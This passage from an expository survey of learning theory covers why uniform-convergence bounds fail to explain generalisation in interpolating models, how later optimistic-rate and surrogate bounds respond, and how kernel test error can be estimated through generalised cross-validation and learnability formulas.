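By 2019 theorists had published many generalisation bounds for neural networks, nearly all of which relied on uniform convergence. Most of these bounds were far above 1, and theorists usually tried to fix this by looking for a smaller class of functions. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that the problem was uniform convergence itself. Over the next two years other theorists worked out how far this is true, mostly for linear regression with many more coordinates than training examples. A kernel method is linear regression on the features that the kernel defines, so their results also bear on the kernel bounds.

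### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter first trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, with training sets of different sizes n. They used one example per step of gradient descent and stopped training once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The margin is the network's output for the correct digit minus its largest output for any other digit.

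The test error fell as n^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from their starting point, which appears in many bounds, grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Nagarajan and Kolter computed two published bounds, one by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues and one by Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky. Both grew as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data divides the test error by 2.7 and multiplies the bounds by 4.8.

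Belkin and colleagues had traced the growth of kernel norms to label noise, but MNIST has almost no label noise. Centring the class of networks somewhere other than the starting weights would not help either, because the distance between two networks trained from the same starting weights on independent samples also grew with n.

The size of the effect depends on the network and how it is trained. With 32 examples per step, the bounds fell as n^(−0.23), while the test error fell as n^(−0.44). With a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds were almost constant, while the test error fell as n^(−0.35). So the bounds do not always grow with n, but in both settings they improved much more slowly than the test error.

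### An accurate classifier with a vacuous bound

Nagarajan and Kolter defined the smallest class that could work, to rule out in at least one case the explanation that the published bounds simply used classes that were too large. They took a collection of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ and kept only the classifiers that the algorithm outputs on those sets. The uniform convergence bound is then the largest value of |L(h) − L̂(h)| over every classifier h in the class and every training set in the collection. A smaller class would omit classifiers that training produces, so no uniform convergence bound for this algorithm and distribution can be tighter than the one given by the best choice of collection.

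They then constructed a problem in which even this bound is close to 1, although the classifier rarely makes a mistake. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, with D much larger than n. The signal coordinates equal 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D, so the noise part z has squared length about 32.

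The algorithm trains a linear classifier from zero weights, with one gradient step of size 1 for each example. On an input with label y and noise part z, the trained classifier outputs

h(x) = 4y + Σᵢ yᵢ ⟨zᵢ, z⟩.

The 4y comes from the signal coordinates, and the sum compares the input's noise with the noise in the training examples. The table gives the typical size of each part for n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, multiplied by y so that a positive total means a correct answer.

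| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training input | 4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 |
| Training input with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 |

The noise in a new input is almost at right angles to all the noise seen in training, so it adds little to the sum, and the classifier gets only about 4 in 100,000 new inputs wrong. On a training input, the sum includes the dot product of the input's noise vector with itself, which is 32.

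Reversing the sign of the noise z in every training input, while keeping the signal and the label, gives a training set exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. The classifier trained on the original set gets all 1,000 reversed examples wrong.

The collection cannot exclude every reversed set if δ is less than 1/4. Each of four events has probability at most δ: the original set lies outside the collection, the reversed set lies outside it, the classifier has a high test error, and the classifier gets some reversed example right. These probabilities sum to less than 1, so some training set avoids all four events. Its classifier has an expected loss near 0 but a loss of 1 on the reversed set, which is in the collection, so the bound is close to 1.

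The trace bound gives a similar result even without label noise. The weight vector has length about 190 and the training margins are about 36, so the norm term 2‖f‖√(tr K)/(γn) is about 1.9. More data does not lower this term, because the squared length of the weights grows in proportion to n.

Nagarajan and Kolter also tested an ordinary network. The inputs lay on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, one for each class. A two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learned to separate them, and its test error fell as n^(−0.5) for n up to 65,536 training examples. To build a bad data set, they moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and switched its label. The new set had the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it. The effect depends on the spheres being close together. With an outer radius of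 2, the network classified both the test points and the moved points correctly.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

A good classifier can perform badly on the reversed training set. To guarantee good predictions, however, a bound only has to rule out the opposite case, a bad classifier that performs well on the training data. Bartlett and Long raised this objection in 2020, as did Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020).

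A one-sided bound limits L(h) − L̂(h), while a two-sided bound limits its absolute value. In the example above, every classifier in the class has an expected loss near 0, so L(h) − L̂(h) cannot be much greater than 0. The theorem therefore applies only to two-sided bounds.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledged this but pointed out that existing techniques produce two-sided bounds, even when the final formula looks one-sided. The theorem based on Rademacher complexity limits L − L̂, but the random signs in the definition of Rademacher complexity are symmetric, so the same number also limits L̂ − L. A Rademacher bound for the example therefore cannot be far below 1.

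PAC-Bayes bounds look more promising. They limit the average loss of a random classifier drawn from a distribution around the trained one. But theorists usually want a bound for the trained classifier itself. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, in the linear example, one standard way of deriving such a bound gives a value that is not vacuous but stays at or above about 0.22 however small the true error becomes.

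Zhou and colleagues noted that a small one-sided gap may also explain nothing. If someone has already proved by other means that an algorithm predicts well, its typical outputs all have a small expected loss, so their one-sided gap is automatically small. A one-sided bound is informative only if its proof doesn't rely on already knowing that the algorithm predicts well.

### Bounds that depend only on the fitted model

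Bartlett and Long asked which tools could guarantee good predictions, so the objection about one-sidedness does not apply to their result. They studied the minimum-norm interpolant in linear regression with squared loss. Bartlett, Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler had earlier shown when this interpolant predicts well despite fitting noisy labels, which they named benign overfitting. The conditions they found involve the eigenvalues of the inputs' true covariance matrix, which the learner does not know. Bartlett and Long wanted to know whether a bound could avoid using these eigenvalues.

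Their theorem covers any bound ε(h, n, δ) on the excess loss, meaning the expected loss minus the lowest achievable loss, that meets three conditions:

- Its value depends only on the fitted function h, the sample size n and the confidence parameter δ.
- It is valid, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution whose inputs and labels have tails no heavier than those of a standard Gaussian.
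- It does not get much worse with more data. Increasing the sample by up to a factor of two multiplies the bound by at most some constant.

For every bound of this kind, however it is derived, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the excess loss of the interpolant is at most a constant times 1/√n, while the bound stays above a fixed positive number with probability at least 1/2. This holds for most sample sizes, and the share of exceptions is at most a constant divided by ln(1/δ).

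The proof compares two situations that produce the same fitted functions. In one, the population consists of 2n distinct inputs, drawn beforehand from a Gaussian distribution, and each label has fresh noise. The learner draws about 1.39n examples, which cover about n distinct inputs because some inputs repeat. For a repeated input, the minimum-norm fit passes through the average of its labels.

In the other case, the learner draws about n examples from the Gaussian distribution itself, with the noise adjusted to match those averages. The distinct inputs and their averaged labels have the same distribution in both cases, and so does the fitted function.

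The learner predicts much worse on the finite population than on the Gaussian one. In the finite population, about 35% of new examples fall on an input that the learner has seen exactly once. On those examples the learned function repeats one noisy label, so its excess loss equals the noise variance. In the Gaussian population, every new input differs from the training inputs, and the excess loss goes to zero. A valid bound must be large for the finite population and, because it depends only on h and n, it must also be large for the Gaussian one. The third condition is needed because the two samples differ in size.

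For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the norm term of the trace bound depends only on the norm of f and on n, so it has the form the theorem describes. The theorem might not apply to a bound that used the training inputs, since such a bound could account for the repeats.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* that using the training error is another way around Bartlett and Long's theorem. In the finite population, repeated inputs come with conflicting labels, so no function fits them all and the training loss is above zero. A bound that applies only when the training loss is exactly zero would not have to cover that population. They also bound the expected loss itself, which includes the noise, whereas Bartlett and Long's theorem concerns the excess over the noise.

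### Uniform convergence among functions that fit the data

Zhou and colleagues had already taken this route for one family of linear regression problems. Each input has a few signal coordinates with variance 1 and many junk coordinates with total variance λ. The label is a linear function of the signal coordinates plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² (earlier sections used σ for a random sign or a kernel width). The number of junk coordinates goes to infinity first, then n does, with λ/n shrinking to zero.

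The junk parts of two different inputs are almost orthogonal, so they add λ to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere. The minimum-norm interpolant therefore makes the same predictions on new inputs as ridge regression on the signal coordinates with penalty λ. It uses the junk coordinates to fit the noise in each training label. Its expected loss approaches σ², the lowest possible, so it is consistent.

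Zhou and colleagues first proved that ordinary uniform convergence fails here. The squared norm of the interpolant grows like σ²n/λ, while the error in the sample covariance matrix of the inputs shrinks only like √(λ/n). A norm ball just large enough to contain the interpolant therefore also contains a function whose generalisation gap is at least the product of these two quantities, roughly √(n/λ), which goes to infinity.

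The two-sided bound still fails when the ball is replaced with the algorithm's typical outputs, as Nagarajan and Kolter had done. In the simplest case, the labels are pure noise. A function fitted to the training set with the signs of the junk features reversed predicts −y at each original input with label y. Its average squared error on the original training set is then 4σ², while its expected loss is σ², and the gap of 3σ² does not shrink with n. The proof covers many interpolation methods besides the minimum-norm one.

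The repair restricts the class to functions with zero training error and norm at most B. This idea was already standard in the 1980s for data without noise. Zhou and colleagues applied it to noisy labels and calculated the worst expected loss in the class exactly. If B is α times the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant, then the worst expected loss tends to

α²σ².

With α = 1, this proves that the minimum-norm interpolant is consistent. If an interpolant's norm is 1.1 times the minimum, its expected loss is at most 1.21σ² in the limit. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact minimum-norm interpolant.

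The formula follows from the fact, used in the first section, that any other interpolant is the minimum-norm one plus an orthogonal function that vanishes at every training input. The squared norm of this added function can be at most (α² − 1)σ²n/λ. Among functions of norm 1 that vanish on the training inputs, the largest average squared value on new inputs is about λ/n. Multiplying the two gives a maximum loss of about (α² − 1)σ² beyond the minimum-norm interpolant's loss of σ².

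### Why the constant must be 1

Bounds of this type existed before 2020 under the name of optimistic rates, which become much smaller when the training loss is low. In 2010 Nathan Srebro, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari had proved such a bound for very general data. Apart from constants and logarithms, it has the form

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ B²ξ/n + √( L̂(f) · B²ξ/n ),

where ξ is a high-probability limit on the squared length of an input. When the training loss is zero, only the first term remains.

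In most of learning theory a constant factor does little harm, because the bound still goes to zero as n grows. Here the bound should tend to σ², the expected loss of the best predictor. B²ξ/n for the minimum-norm interpolant already tends to σ², so multiplying it by any constant above 1 leaves an error that does not vanish as n grows.

Koehler and colleagues plot an example in which the noise variance is 0.5 and always predicting zero gives a loss of 1. An extra factor of 2 in the bound would raise it to 1, so it would guarantee no improvement over always predicting zero. Zhou and colleagues put the factor in the 2010 theorem at 200,000 log³ n, which is about 66 million for n = 1,000 with natural logarithms.

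Zhou and colleagues conjectured that the bound holds with a factor of 1 far beyond their own setting. Koehler and colleagues proved this for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and any covariance matrix Σ. With high probability, every w with zero training error and norm at most B satisfies

L(w) ≤ (1 + γ) B² tr Σ / n,

where γ is now a small correction that vanishes as n grows. The radius B must be at least the norm of the true coefficients w*.

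The proof uses Yehoram Gordon's 1985 comparison theorem to replace the random matrix of training inputs with a single Gaussian vector. The expected loss of an interpolating w is then at most about 1/n times the squared inner product of w with a random vector with covariance Σ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this squared inner product by B² times the vector's squared length, which is about tr Σ. The trace bound of 2002 uses the same inequality but bounds the gap by the inner product rather than its square.

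Koehler and colleagues also sharpened the result by splitting Σ into a few directions with large variance and a remainder Σ₂. The trace of Σ₂ then replaces the trace of Σ. They showed that the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant is at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/tr Σ₂). Together, the two results prove that it is consistent if three things happen as n grows:

- The number of large-variance directions becomes negligible compared with n.
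- The total remaining variance, multiplied by ‖w*‖², becomes negligible compared with n.
- The remaining variance is spread over many more than n directions. The measure of spread is (tr Σ₂)²/tr(Σ₂²), which equals the number of directions when they all have the same variance.

These conditions are slightly more general than the earlier ones for benign overfitting. The same method works for other norms. It gave the first proof that the interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute weights is consistent when the labels are noisy and the inputs are Gaussian, although the number of features must grow faster than exponentially with n.

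### The new bound in the two-cluster example

In the two-cluster example, each point's feature vector has a part with squared length 0.8 that the whole cluster shares and a part with squared length 0.2 that is unique to the point. These correspond to the signal and the junk of Zhou and colleagues, with λ = 0.2. Splitting off the two cluster directions, which have large variance, makes the main term of the sharper bound 0.2B²/n, where B² is the supervision complexity.

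The table compares it with the norm term of the margin bound and with the true squared loss on new points, assuming new labels contain the same noise as the training labels.

| Labels | yᵀK⁻¹y | Norm term of the margin bound | 0.2B²/n | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.50 | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.00 |
| 25 flipped per cluster | 952 | 1.95 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Random (average) | 4,990 | 4.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

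The supervision complexity made the margin bound vacuous for the flipped labels, but here the same number gives the loss almost exactly. A prediction with the wrong sign has a squared error of at least 1, so the error rate cannot exceed the expected squared loss. With a squared loss of 0.19, at most 19% of new points are misclassified, and the true figure is 5%.

When noise flips a share p of the labels, the trace bound's quantity B² tr K/n² averages at least 4p(1 − p). This is the variance of a label given its input, and no predictor has an expected squared loss below it. A function that fits noise should therefore be expected to have a large norm, whether or not it predicts well. The margin bound uses twice the square root of B² tr K/n², which turns 0.95 into 1.95.

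The example also shows how far other interpolants can differ from the minimum-norm one. A function that fits all the flipped labels with a norm 10% larger can predict 0.70 instead of 0.90 on new points in both clusters, which raises the squared loss from 0.19 to 0.23, a factor of 1.21. An interpolant needs a norm at least 1.77 times the minimum to get the sign wrong on a whole cluster.

These numbers illustrate the formula but are not a guarantee, because neither the inputs nor the noise in the example is Gaussian. The theorem's correction γ also contains a constant that the proof only shows to be at most 66. With that value and δ = 0.05, the theorem would not apply to a problem with two large-variance directions until n reached about 43,000, and the correction would then double the bound.

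### Bounding a substitute for the trained model

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, offered a different defence. They accept that the interpolant belongs to no class with a small two-sided gap, and they prove this for linear regression. They then apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a different predictor that behaves like the interpolant on new data but belongs to a simpler class. The gap of the interpolant splits into three parts:

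- the expected loss of the interpolant minus that of the surrogate
- the surrogate's own generalisation gap
- the training loss of the surrogate minus that of the interpolant

Uniform convergence has to control only the surrogate's gap. For linear regression, Negrea and colleagues used the minimum-norm function that fits the noise-free training labels as the surrogate. In the two-cluster example with 5% of the labels flipped, the noise-free targets are +0.9 and −0.9, the average labels in each cluster. The surrogate has a norm of 1.4, compared with 30.9 for the interpolant, and its norm term in the margin bound is 0.09. It predicts almost the same values as the interpolant on new points, so the first two parts are close to zero. The whole gap of 0.19 comes from the training loss, because the surrogate does not fit the noise.

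They proved that the surrogate's gap vanishes under the conditions for benign overfitting, and recovered essentially the same limit on the interpolant's expected loss. An earlier version assumed slightly weaker conditions, but Tsigler found an error in its proof.

Negrea and colleagues also gave an example whose surrogate does not involve label noise. Its classifier labels strings of 2d bits and makes a mistake only when a new string is the exact opposite of a training string. Its errors are extremely rare, but two-sided uniform convergence fails for the same reason as in Nagarajan and Kolter's example. The surrogate keeps all but k bits of each training string and averages over the possible values of the other k. With strings of 100 bits and 1,000 examples, their bound on the gap is 0.014 for k = 20 and about 0.00001 for k = 30.

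This approach explains why an interpolant can predict well, but nobody can compute the bound from a real training set because the noise-free labels are unknown. Koehler and colleagues add that it does not identify a small norm as the reason for success or predict how badly other low-norm interpolants might do. Their own main quantity, B² tr Σ/n, requires only the norm of the fitted function and the average squared length of the inputs, which can be calculated or estimated from the training data.

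### Linear models and neural networks

The theorems on both sides concern models that are linear in their trained weights, apart from artificial constructions such as the classifier for bit strings. Nagarajan and Kolter proved their negative result for the linear classifier and for an infinitely wide network in which only the output weights change. Their evidence for ordinary networks is the two-spheres experiment. They conjecture that trained networks have a simple decision boundary with tiny fluctuations around individual training points, and that these fluctuations make uniform convergence fail without affecting test error. The MNIST experiment fits this picture, but it shows only that particular bounds behave badly.

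The positive results require Gaussian inputs, or noise in the inputs that acts like many independent Gaussian coordinates. The features of a kernel are fixed functions of the original input and are generally not Gaussian. When the input has few dimensions, the features may not have enough spare directions to absorb label noise. In 2021, Koehler and colleagues expected a version of their bound to hold for non-Gaussian data, but left that open, along with any extension to deep networks.

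The disagreement is therefore narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Zhou and colleagues and Negrea and colleagues also proved that two-sided bounds can fail, and Nagarajan and Kolter did not rule out bounds restricted to functions that fit the data. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan suggested that future work might modify uniform convergence or build assumptions about the data into the bounds. In the thesis itself, he instead estimated a network's test error directly from unlabelled data.

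## Estimating test error instead of bounding it, 2019 to 2026

Nagarajan's estimate of test error uses unlabelled data, but for kernel methods the training set is enough. The kernel matrix K and the targets y, which also determine the bounds, give an estimate of the squared loss on new data that is often within 10% of the true value. Unlike a bound, which holds with a stated probability for any distribution, this estimate is accurate only if the data behave like the random model used to derive it.

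### The kernel alignment risk estimator

Kernel ridge regression with a penalty λ uses the weights α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y, and as λ goes to zero it becomes the minimum-norm interpolant. Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, proposed estimating its expected squared loss by

ρ = [ (1/n) yᵀ(K/n + λI)⁻²y ] / [ (1/n) tr (K/n + λI)⁻¹ ]².

The numerator is closely related to the training error. Ridge regression leaves the residuals λ(K/n + λI)⁻¹y, so the average squared training error is λ² times the numerator. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by λ² gives

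ρ = (training error) / s², where s = (1/n) Σᵢ λ/(λ + λ̂ᵢ)

and λ̂ᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. Ridge regression leaves a fraction λ/(λ + λ̂ᵢ) of the labels unfitted along the ith eigenvector, and s is the average of these fractions. When s is small, the method has fitted almost everything, and the training error has to be scaled up a great deal. As λ goes to zero, the training error and s² both vanish, but their ratio tends to

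ρ₀ = n yᵀK⁻²y / (tr K⁻¹)².

Peter Craven and Grace Wahba introduced the formula in 1978 as generalised cross-validation, and Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) use it under that name in *More Than a Toy*. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also notes that the formula, under its new name, is the same as generalised cross-validation.

Cross-validation explains where ρ₀ comes from. Its leave-one-out version removes one example, fits the other n − 1 and records the error on the one it removed. This seems to require n separate fits, but for an interpolant one is enough. Let f₋ᵢ be the interpolant of the other examples and rᵢ = yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) its error on example i. If we change the label yᵢ to f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), the minimum-norm interpolant of the changed labels is f₋ᵢ itself, which puts no weight on xᵢ. The ith entry of K⁻¹ times the changed labels is therefore zero. Since the labels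 changed only by rᵢ in one place, this means αᵢ − rᵢ(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ = 0, so

rᵢ = αᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

Generalised cross-validation replaces each diagonal entry (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ with the average of all n, and the mean of the squared errors is then ρ₀.

In the two-cluster example, all the diagonal entries are equal, so the two methods give the same estimate. With 25 labels flipped in each cluster, yᵀK⁻²y is 810/400.2² + 190/0.2² = 4,750 and tr K⁻¹ is 4,990. The estimate is 1,000 × 4,750/4,990² = 0.191. The true expected squared loss, when new labels have the same noise, is 0.190.

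The last row of the table uses the kernel from the second section that gives similarity 0 to every pair of distinct inputs and therefore predicts 0 at every new input.

| Kernel and labels | yᵀK⁻¹y | Norm term of the margin bound | Estimate ρ₀ | True squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, clean | 2.50 | 0.10 | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 |
| Two clusters, 25 flipped per cluster | 952 | 1.95 | 0.191 | 0.190 |
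| Two clusters, random (average) | 4,990 | 4.47 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| Identity matrix, any labels of ±1 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |

The second and fourth rows have almost the same supervision complexity, 952 and 1,000, and almost the same margin bound, but the predictor in the second row is as good as any can be and the one in the fourth is useless. The kernels differ in the squared norm they need to fit noise. The average supervision complexity of coin-toss labels is exactly tr K⁻¹, which is 4,990 for the cluster kernel and 1,000 for the identity matrix. Under the cluster kernel, the flipped labels need only a fifth of the squared norm that random labels would need. Under the identity matrix, every labelling needs the same squared norm as random labels.

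The estimator makes a comparison of this kind through its denominator. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.2, each unit of squared label length adds 1/0.2² = 25 to yᵀK⁻²y, and the denominator divides by 4.99², which is also about 25. This cancels the effect of the spikes and leaves 190/1,000, the variance of the labels within the clusters, which no predictor can avoid.

The estimate also works with a ridge penalty. With the penalty of 5 that Hu and colleagues' method used in the same example, the training error rises from 0 to 0.176 and s is 0.96. The estimate is still 0.191, and the true loss is 0.190.

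### Learnability

The theory behind the estimate replaces the eigenvectors of K with functions defined on the whole distribution. An eigenfunction φᵢ with eigenvalue λᵢ satisfies E[k(x, x′)φᵢ(x′)] = λᵢφᵢ(x), where the average is over x′. The eigenvalues of K/n approach the λᵢ as n grows. The ridge is still written λ, without a subscript. Any target function that the kernel can approximate is a sum Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ.

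In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) estimated the average error over random training sets instead of the worst case. They worked out how one more random example changes the error along each eigenfunction, then treated the number of examples, n, as continuous to get a differential equation. The result is approximate because one step replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages. They also derived the same formula using the replica method from statistical physics.

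The formula predicts that the error falls fastest along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. For the neural tangent kernel and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the method learns the target in stages, first the linear part with about d examples, then the quadratic part with about d². In 100 dimensions, that means roughly 100 and 10,000 examples.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, rewrote the theory in terms of one quantity per eigenfunction. To find the learnability of φᵢ, one trains on noise-free values of φᵢ and measures how much of φᵢ the learned function contains, averaged over training sets. The result is between 0 and 1. It is approximately

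Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

where the single number κ solves Σᵢ Lᵢ + nλ/κ = n. Eigenfunctions with eigenvalues far above κ are almost fully learned, and those far below it are almost entirely missed. Jacot and colleagues had called the same number the signal capture threshold.

Simon and colleagues proved that, without a ridge, the learnabilities add up to exactly n for any kernel and any complete set of orthogonal functions. Each new example therefore adds one unit of learnability, and the kernel determines how the total is divided among the functions. A larger eigenvalue for one function can only lower the learnability of the others, so no kernel learns every function well.

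The expected squared loss on new data, including noise of variance σ² in the new labels, is then approximately

E₀ × ( Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ² ), where E₀ = n / (n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²).

The sum in brackets is the part of the target that the method misses. The factor E₀, the overfitting coefficient, measures how much the test error grows from fitting whatever the kernel cannot learn.

In the two-cluster example, the two functions that are constant on a cluster have eigenvalue 0.4. The remaining variance of 0.2 comes from the spikes, which are spread over an unlimited number of directions with eigenvalues near zero. This gives κ = 0.0002, so each cluster function has learnability 0.9995. The other 998 units of learnability are divided among so many directions that their squares add almost nothing to Σᵢ Lᵢ², which is about 2. E₀ is therefore 1.002, and the expected loss is 1.002 × 0.19, or 0.190.

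This formula requires the true eigenvalues and the target function, so Wei and colleagues call it the "omniscient" estimate. Jacot and colleagues removed this requirement by showing that the expected test error is about (κ/λ)² times the expected training error, whatever the target function, and that κ is close to the reciprocal of (1/n) tr (K/n + λI)⁻¹. Substituting this approximation for κ into the first result gives ρ.

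The noise level does not appear in ρ either. In the formula for the loss, a unit of noise variance has the same effect as a unit of target variance along an eigenfunction with learnability zero. Wei and colleagues make this exact by adding an input coordinate that holds the noise, scaled close to zero. The noisy problem is then the limit of noise-free problems with very complicated targets, so the estimator does not need to separate noise from signal.

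Much of this rests on an assumption called universality, that Gaussian features with the same variances would give the same error. The theorems of Jacot and colleagues also contain error terms that grow without limit as the ridge goes to zero, so they give no guarantee for interpolants. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) closed much of this gap by proving that generalised cross-validation is close to the test error for every ridge in a range that includes zero, with explicit error terms for finite n. The proof requires that the kernel's eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues do not take extreme values too often, and that the rest together add an almost constant diagonal to K. The paper verifies these conditions for several classical cases, including kernels that depend on the angle between inputs on a high-dimensional sphere.

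### When fitting noise does harm

Interpolation is safe when most of the n units of learnability are spread over far more than n eigenfunctions, because the overfitting coefficient E₀ is then close to 1. If all n units go to the first n eigenfunctions, Σᵢ Lᵢ² equals n and E₀ is infinite.

A change to the two-cluster example shows both cases. Suppose the individual part of each point, which had its own direction, is now a random Gaussian vector in p dimensions with the same average squared length of 0.2. All the points then share these p directions. The formula gives the following values for n = 1,000 and 5% label noise.

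| Spare directions p | E₀ | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 10.8 | 2.05 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.003 | 0.19 |

With 1,100 directions, the interpolant does worse than always predicting zero. With 2,000, its loss is twice the smallest possible, and this stays true if n and p grow in proportion.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, had proved when the harm disappears, without using the Gaussian approximation. They sort the eigenvalues in decreasing order and describe the ones after the kth by two effective ranks,

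r_k = ( Σ_{i>k} λᵢ ) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = ( Σ_{i>k} λᵢ )² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

R_k is the count of directions that measured spread in the interpolation-only bounds, and r_k is a similar count that is never larger. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The expected excess loss caused by noise is then at least a constant times

σ² ( k*/n + n/R_{k*} ),

and an upper bound of the same form holds with high probability. The first term comes from the directions that the method learns properly, and the second from the directions that absorb the noise. In the modified example k* is 2 once p is large enough, and R is p, so the second term is 1,000/p. The signal must also survive, which requires the sum of all the eigenvalues to be small compared with n. These are almost the same conditions that the interpolation-only bounds later recovered, but here the lower bound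 shows that the conditions on the noise are necessary.

For a fixed kernel, the conditions are hard to meet. If the eigenvalues follow a power law, λᵢ = i^(−a) with a > 1, then r_k is about k/(a − 1). It reaches a given multiple of n only when k is proportional to n, so k*/n does not shrink as n grows. Bartlett and colleagues proved that eigenvalues of the form 1/(i ln^β i) with β > 1, whose sum is barely finite, do allow benign overfitting. Even then, k*/n falls only like 1/ln n, so going from 1,000 examples to a million halves it.

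Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, asked what happens to the kernels that fail the test. They called overfitting benign if the expected loss approaches the best possible value as n grows, tempered if it settles at a higher finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, reaches the error of random guessing. They found the following with the learnability formula:

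- Adding any fixed positive constant to the diagonal of K makes the fit benign. So does the very slow decay that Bartlett and colleagues identified.
- Power-law decay with exponent a and no ridge is tempered, and the expected loss tends to aσ².
- Decay at least as fast as i^(−log i) is catastrophic.

The power-law result follows from replacing the sums with integrals, which makes the sum of the Lᵢ² equal to 1 − 1/a times the sum of the Lᵢ. The Lᵢ sum to n, so E₀ = n/(n − n(1 − 1/a)) = a.

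For inputs on a d-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues of the Laplacian kernel and of the tangent kernel of ReLU networks fall with exponent (d + 1)/d. The predicted excess loss is therefore σ²/d, which is small in high dimensions but never vanishes. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall much faster, so its overfitting is catastrophic without a ridge.

The Gaussian kernel's catastrophic overfitting occurs in the limit of infinite sample size, and a data set of practical size can be far from that limit. Mallinar and colleagues trained on pure noise and found that the kernel's error started to rise at a larger sample size when the input dimension was higher. The result is consistent with the experiments of Belkin and colleagues in 2018, in which the Gaussian interpolant lost only 1.3 percentage points to label noise on MNIST.

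### Laplacian kernels in a fixed dimension

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, had already proved that the Laplacian kernel cannot be benign in a fixed dimension, without any Gaussian assumption. Their theorem assumes that the dimension is odd, the density of the inputs is bounded above and below on a ball, the target is smooth, and the noise adds or subtracts 1 at random. With probability close to 1, the interpolant's excess squared loss stays above a positive constant that does not depend on n, even if the kernel width is chosen using the data.

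The proof covers every kernel width in two cases. If the kernel is wide compared with the typical distance between neighbouring points, the interpolant is too smooth to return quickly to the true function after fitting a noisy label, so it is wrong in a region around that point. If the kernel is narrow, the interpolant consists of separate spikes and is close to zero over much of the space between them, so it misses much of the target.

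A kernel with a different shape can avoid the problem. *Benign Overfitting with Quantum Kernels* (2025) describes "spiky-smooth" kernels, which Moritz Haas and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each is the sum of a smooth kernel, which learns the target, and a small, very narrow one, which fits the noise. This allows benign overfitting in a fixed dimension. The kernel in the two-cluster example is an extreme version of this design.

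Benign overfitting also depends on the target. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the average label is exactly linear in the features. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that without this assumption, the minimum-norm predictor is generally not asymptotically optimal, even if the input variances are the standard ones for benign overfitting.

For ordinary neural networks the evidence is experimental. Mallinar and colleagues trained Wide ResNets, a type of image classifier, to fit every label in a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with some labels flipped. More data did not bring the test error down to the optimum. The error on clean test images approached a linear function of the share of flipped labels, with a slope of about one, as it would if each image were given the label of its nearest training example. On a two-class version of SVHN, networks whose training was stopped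 early came close to the optimum even with considerable noise. These results suggest that fully trained networks overfit in the tempered way, although even the largest experiments used data sets of only moderate size.

Theorems for small networks also show that the harm from overfitting depends on the input dimension. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), two-layer networks trained on constant labels with random flips overfit benignly if the input dimension is at least of order n² log n, where n is the number of training examples, but only temperedly in one dimension. For 1,000 examples, n² log n is about 7 million.

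### Tests on real data

Jacot and colleagues compared their estimator with the true squared loss on 2,000 images of the digits 7 and 9 and on 1,000 records from the Higgs data set in particle physics. They used three kernels with many widths and ridges, and the estimate followed the true loss closely throughout. With only 200 images, minimising the estimate gave the best width and ridge, as did four-fold cross-validation, which takes more computation to optimise. The likelihood, another common criterion for choosing kernels, led to ridges that were too large.

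Misiakiewicz and Saeed tested the omniscient formula for kernel regression without a ridge penalty on MNIST. They estimated the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from 25,000 images and predicted the error of three interpolating kernels at training sizes up to 20,000. The predictions agreed with the measured errors averaged over 50 repetitions.

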